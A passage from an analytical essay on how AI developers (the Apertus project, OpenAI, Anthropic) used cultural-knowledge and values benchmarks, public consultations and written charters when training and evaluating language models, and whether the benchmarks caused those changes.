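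CultureLLM's training data blurs this distinction. Its Arabic model learns to reply "strongly agree" when someone asks whether men make better political leaders, as if the opinion were its own. Ramezani and Xu's training sentences began with phrases such as "A person in the United States believes", which attributed the opinion to the people who held it. Re3Culture's two perspectives offer another way to do this, since a model could learn what a community expects separately from what its members personally endorse.

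Separating the two doesn't settle what a model should advise. Someone in Lagos who asks whether to take a job abroad or stay with ageing parents wants a recommendation, and any recommendation gives one value more weight than another. Human rights don't determine which choice is right, so there is a good case for letting the user's own priorities, or local ones, shape the answer. Human-rights principles could then limit how far a model adapts. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing such principles into a model's constitution, though they expect this to resolve the tension only partly.

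People would also disagree about where the limits are. When two of the researchers checked 150 answers against the Universal Declaration, they disagreed on 12% of them. One dispute was over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a personal preference.

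## What developers changed in training and evaluation

Developers' own reports are evidence of what they do with the models they release, which academic fine-tuning experiments can't show. The strength of that evidence depends on how the developer used a benchmark. If a report only cites a benchmark, that is weak evidence that the benchmark changed anything. A published score at least shows that the developer ran the test. The evidence is stronger if the developer used the scores to choose training data or model versions, and strongest if the developer trained the model on the benchmark's contents.

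### BLEnD and CulturalBench in the Swiss model Apertus

Apertus is a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The project publishes its models, training data, code and methods, so outsiders can check most of its decisions. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their pretraining text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English.

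The Apertus team tested its models on BLEnD and CulturalBench. It also used INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, and SwitzerlandQA, its own test in English and Switzerland's four national languages. Its list of post-training benchmarks includes neither GlobalOpinionQA nor NormAd, so the tests measure cultural knowledge, but not whose opinions the models express or how they judge an act under local norms.

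Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the 8B model leads the fully open models (those released with their data and code) in cultural knowledge. Its average over five tests is higher than that of any fully open model from another developer, but other models of its size beat it on BLEnD and CulturalBench. The table shows four of the five tests.

| Fully open model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | INCLUDE | SwitzerlandQA |
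|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 63.6% | 72.8% | 54.3% | 63.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 66.4% | 74.4% | 44.4% | 56.0% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 62.7% | 61.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Marin 8B | 61.9% | 73.4% | 38.9% | 53.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.8% | 72.8% | 36.3% | 47.2% |

Apertus's lead comes from the multilingual tests. The team ran BLEnD and CulturalBench only in English, as multiple-choice questions. OLMo 2, which has no multilingual focus, scored the same as Apertus on CulturalBench and only about three points lower on BLEnD. The models differ in other ways too, but Apertus's broad language coverage seems to have helped it more on the multilingual tests than on English questions about other cultures.

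A published score can also mislead, because it depends heavily on how the developer ran the test. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) retested some of the same pretrained models a year later.

| Pretrained model | CulturalBench, 2025 report | CulturalBench, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 55.2% | 69.7% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 58.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 67.2% |

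The models hadn't changed, so the method or the version of the test must have changed. The 8B Apertus model's lead over Llama shrank from 12.1 points to 2.5. Training the 8B model on another 4 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) raised its score by only 0.2 points, to 69.9%. Comparing the new model's score with the 2025 figure would show an improvement of nearly 15 points, almost none of it due to training.

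BLEnD and CulturalBench probably also influenced the choice of training data. The team revised its mixture of fine-tuning examples eight times and tested each version on its benchmark suite. It excluded six benchmarks from these decisions, but BLEnD and CulturalBench were not among the six. Their effect on the mixture was likely small because they were only two of more than two dozen tests in the suite.

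Scores on cultural tests can also rise without cultural training data. Xu and colleagues report that preference tuning raised the newer 70B model's cultural-knowledge score by 8.7 points. The tuning prompts covered subjects such as reasoning, code and multilingual chat, and the judge rated answers for general qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The model may have become better at using what it already knew, or at answering in the form the tests required.

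### PRISM's questions without its ratings

PRISM had a more direct role in training the first Apertus models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite its finding that preferences vary between countries as a reason for handling controversial subjects separately. They also added PRISM's prompts to their training data, in a process with four steps:

1. A Chinese model, Qwen3-32B, sorted the prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones. The team added prompts from PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects to the first group, which ended up with 72,698 prompts.
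2. Five Llama and Qwen models answered the controversial prompts, some of them while playing invented people. The fine-tuned Apertus model added ten answers of its own to each prompt.
3. Qwen3-32B rated every answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter, a set of principles that the team had written.
4. Training rewarded each answer according to how it compared with Apertus's own ten.

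The reward in the last step is

R(y) = (1/10) Σⱼ 1[s(yⱼ) ≤ s(y)],

where s is the charter rating, yⱼ is one of Apertus's ten answers, and the bracket counts as 1 when the comparison is true and 0 otherwise. An answer rated at least as highly as eight of the ten gets a reward of 0.8.

A PRISM participant in Kenya could influence which questions Apertus trained on, but Qwen judged the answers using the charter, not the participants' ratings. Even if all 8,011 PRISM conversations had qualified, their opening messages would have made up only 11% of the controversial prompts.

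The sorting in the first step also matters, because prompts classed as uncontroversial went to a general-purpose reward model that did not use the charter. To choose and check the classifier, the team collected 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL. The classifier's labels matched theirs 73% of the time, and the volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items. People elsewhere might sort the prompts differently, for example when deciding whether a question about living with one's parents-in-law has a neutral answer.

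For the newer models, Xu and colleagues tried PRISM's prompts again, along with three other collections. They found that a set of 8,354 safety prompts worked best for teaching the charter, and used that set alone. The first Apertus models therefore provide examples of all four kinds of use:

| Use | Example in the first Apertus models |
|---|---|
| Citation | PRISM's finding that preferences vary between countries |
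| Published score | BLEnD and CulturalBench |
| Choosing training data | Probably BLEnD and CulturalBench, among many other tests |
| Training data | PRISM's prompts, but not its participants' ratings |

### A charter based on Swiss values

The Swiss AI Charter has eleven articles, on subjects such as preventing harm, respectful communication and human control. It draws on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus and respect for cultural diversity. Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed across the articles that chatbots should follow them. The article on not giving advice that requires a professional licence had the lowest agreement, at 92.6%.

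The team takes this as evidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The survey shows that the charter is acceptable in Switzerland, but it included only Swiss residents, so it can't show whether the charter is distinctively Swiss. People in Nigeria or Japan would probably also want a chatbot to use verified facts and avoid harm.

Even a distinctively Swiss charter would do little to reduce the WEIRD skew, since Switzerland was already among the countries closest to GPT-4-turbo on Tao and colleagues' map. But the charter makes the developers' choice of values public, and a team in Jordan could use the same method with its own principles.

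The newer models learn the charter through written feedback. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, is given the charter and an answer from Apertus, and generates suggestions for improving the answer. Apertus then recalculates the probability of each word in its answer, with these suggestions added to the original prompt. Training moves the model towards producing those probabilities from the prompt alone. The table shows Xu and colleagues' scores for how well the models followed the charter after each stage.

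| Stage | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| Preference tuning | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| Training on the charter | 66.7 | Not in the released model |

The largest gains came from preference tuning, in which the judges rated answers on general quality rather than on whether they followed the charter. A high charter score may therefore mostly mean that a model gives clear, careful answers.

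The team also accepted weaker adherence to the charter to protect performance in mathematics. When Apertus criticized its own answers, the trained model followed the charter better than when Qwen was the judge (a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%). But it lost about 3% in mathematics, so the team chose Qwen. The team left the charter stage out of the released 70B model because the stage seemed to harm mathematics there as well. After the release, the team traced that problem to inconsistent software settings, and once these were fixed, the stage raised the charter score by 2.4%.

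### IndQA: OpenAI's test for India

OpenAI created IndQA in response to weaknesses in existing multilingual tests. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, English and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The questions cover ten subjects, from food and sport to law, ethics and religion. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed them include poets, professors, journalists and a chess grandmaster.

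Each question has its own marking scheme. The experts list what a good answer should include or avoid and give each item a weight, and a model checks which items the answer satisfies:

score = (weights of satisfied items) / (all weights).

Suppose a question about a temple has three items worth 5, 3 and 2 points. An answer that satisfies the first and third scores 7 out of 10. This scoring avoids BLEnD's problem with correct answers phrased in unexpected words, and it can reward reasoning as well as facts. But it relies on the experts' idea of a good answer, and poets and professors don't represent Indians as a whole. Some of the questions on ethics or religion may touch on values, but the score doesn't compare a model's values with those of the Indian public.

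OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed to answer acceptably. It warns that this could put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors. The filter can also exaggerate progress between OpenAI's older and newer models. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, independently of each other. If the developer keeps only the 500 that the older model failed, the newer one will score about 50% and the older one zero. OpenAI's filter used several models, including GPT-5 for some of the questions, so the real effect is harder to estimate. OpenAI reports significant improvement over time, with caveats, and substantial room for more.

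IndQA is a documented change in evaluation, and OpenAI says it plans to use the test to track its models. That isn't evidence that OpenAI changed its training data or the people who rate answers.

### Asking the public about written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that they did this because a small number of developers were deciding models' values with little public input. Participants proposed and voted on principles through Polis, an online discussion tool, and Anthropic then trained a new model on the resulting constitution. Anthropic found that participants agreed with the company's own constitution on some points and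 had different preferences on others.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained on the publicly written constitution with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The first showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks, but it was an experimental model. The participants were also all American, so the project could make the principles more representative of the United States but not of other countries.

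OpenAI's consultation was more international. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company consulted more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

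Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, without reading the Model Spec. A model wrote three of the answers to represent different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. This partly avoids the lack of variety among answers that Zhang and colleagues criticized in other preference data.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, guessing would give 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

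An average of 80% can hide a large difference between countries. If Americans made a third of the judgments and agreed 90% of the time, the average would still be 80% if everyone else agreed only 75% of the time. OpenAI's post gives agreement overall and by section of the Model Spec, but not by country. The company has published the data for other researchers to analyse.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model generated changes to the text and kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that participants would value a model's attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automatic method missed.

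OpenAI reports that it adopted some changes for the next version, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as whether looser rules could allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask participants to approve the final wording. It acknowledges that some disagreements reflect cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several defaults.

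The documented result of the consultation is therefore a change to written principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so the changes could affect later models. But the consultation post doesn't compare a model's behaviour before and after the changes, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT's answers moved closer to opinion in Kenya or India.

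### Pledges in New Delhi and models for particular regions

Governments have begun to ask for cultural evaluation as well. In February 2026, India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two voluntary commitments there, one to share anonymized data on how people use AI and the other to strengthen evaluations across languages, cultures and real-world uses (The Statesman, 2026, *'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*).

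The minister said leading AI companies made these commitments, together with Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket, as quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. The Statesman instead describes them as commitments by the participating nations.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the non-binding pledge on multilingual evaluation the first of its kind. According to *The Big Picture*, an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme. In that account, the pledge on usage data is due by the next summit, but the pledge on evaluation has no deadline.

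The published summaries leave companies free to choose their own tests. OpenAI had released IndQA three months before the summit, so it already had a test it could cite. A company could also keep the pledge by testing a model's comprehension of Marathi without testing its moral judgments on topics such as arranged marriage.

Other developers have built models for particular countries or regions. A report by the company Chromatics AI, summarized in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, describes Egypt's Horus, Nigeria's N-ATLaS, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Latin America's Latam-GPT and Thailand's OpenThaiGPT as attempts to build AI around local languages and cultural contexts. This third-party description of their purpose doesn't show that any of the models expresses local values. AceGPT gives reason for caution because it was trained on Arabic, yet Nguyen and Ahmad's rough estimate didn't place it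 near any country in the Middle East.

Regional models can do well on cultural knowledge, but not all do. ALLaM, a Saudi model for Arabic and English, had the best BLEnD and CulturalBench scores among the fully open models of its size that Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested. Italy's Minerva scored only 40.4% on BLEnD and 64.0% on CulturalBench.

### Did the benchmarks cause these changes?

OpenAI's stated reasons for building IndQA are mainly commercial and linguistic. It says that India is ChatGPT's second-largest market and that about a billion people there don't use English as their primary language. It also wanted a new test because leading models' scores on MMMLU, an older multilingual test, had become too high and too similar to show progress. OpenAI also criticizes existing tests for relying on translation and multiple choice. Academic researchers make a similar criticism, but OpenAI's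 post doesn't mention BLEnD or CulturalBench.

GlobalOpinionQA can't have prompted Anthropic's early principle about considering perspectives from outside the United States, because Anthropic had already used that principle to train the model that Durmus and colleagues tested. The principle evidently wasn't enough to remove the skew they found.

The later experiment with a public constitution has a closer connection to GlobalOpinionQA through Esin Durmus, who led the work on the benchmark and co-wrote Huang and colleagues' paper. But Anthropic's stated concern about developers holding too much power over models' values explains the experiment better than the skew that GlobalOpinionQA revealed. Recruiting only Americans would have been an odd way to correct that skew if doing so had been the main aim.

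Apertus provides the best evidence of direct influence, since its developers cite PRISM as a reason for treating controversial subjects separately. Language coverage, however, was a goal from the project's start. The research helped persuade the team that one general standard wasn't enough, but they replaced it with Swiss principles rather than the preferences PRISM had collected around the world.

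More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A company that wants more Indian users has a reason to measure how well its model serves them, and it can copy or improve the methods of earlier benchmarks. Companies that publish less than the Apertus project could also be using GlobalOpinionQA or NormAd internally, for example to choose between versions of a model, without outsiders knowing. Clear evidence of influence would be a report in which a developer found that its model matched some population poorly, changed its raters or training examples in response, and measured the difference.

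Which explanation is right matters because developers choosing by market would prioritize different populations than developers choosing by survey results. India was an obvious first choice for OpenAI because of its size, and the company says it wants to create similar tests for other regions. The countries whose survey responses differed most from the models' included Ethiopia, Jordan and Libya, which are much smaller markets. If commercial reach decides the order, people in those countries are likely to wait longest for a test of their own.
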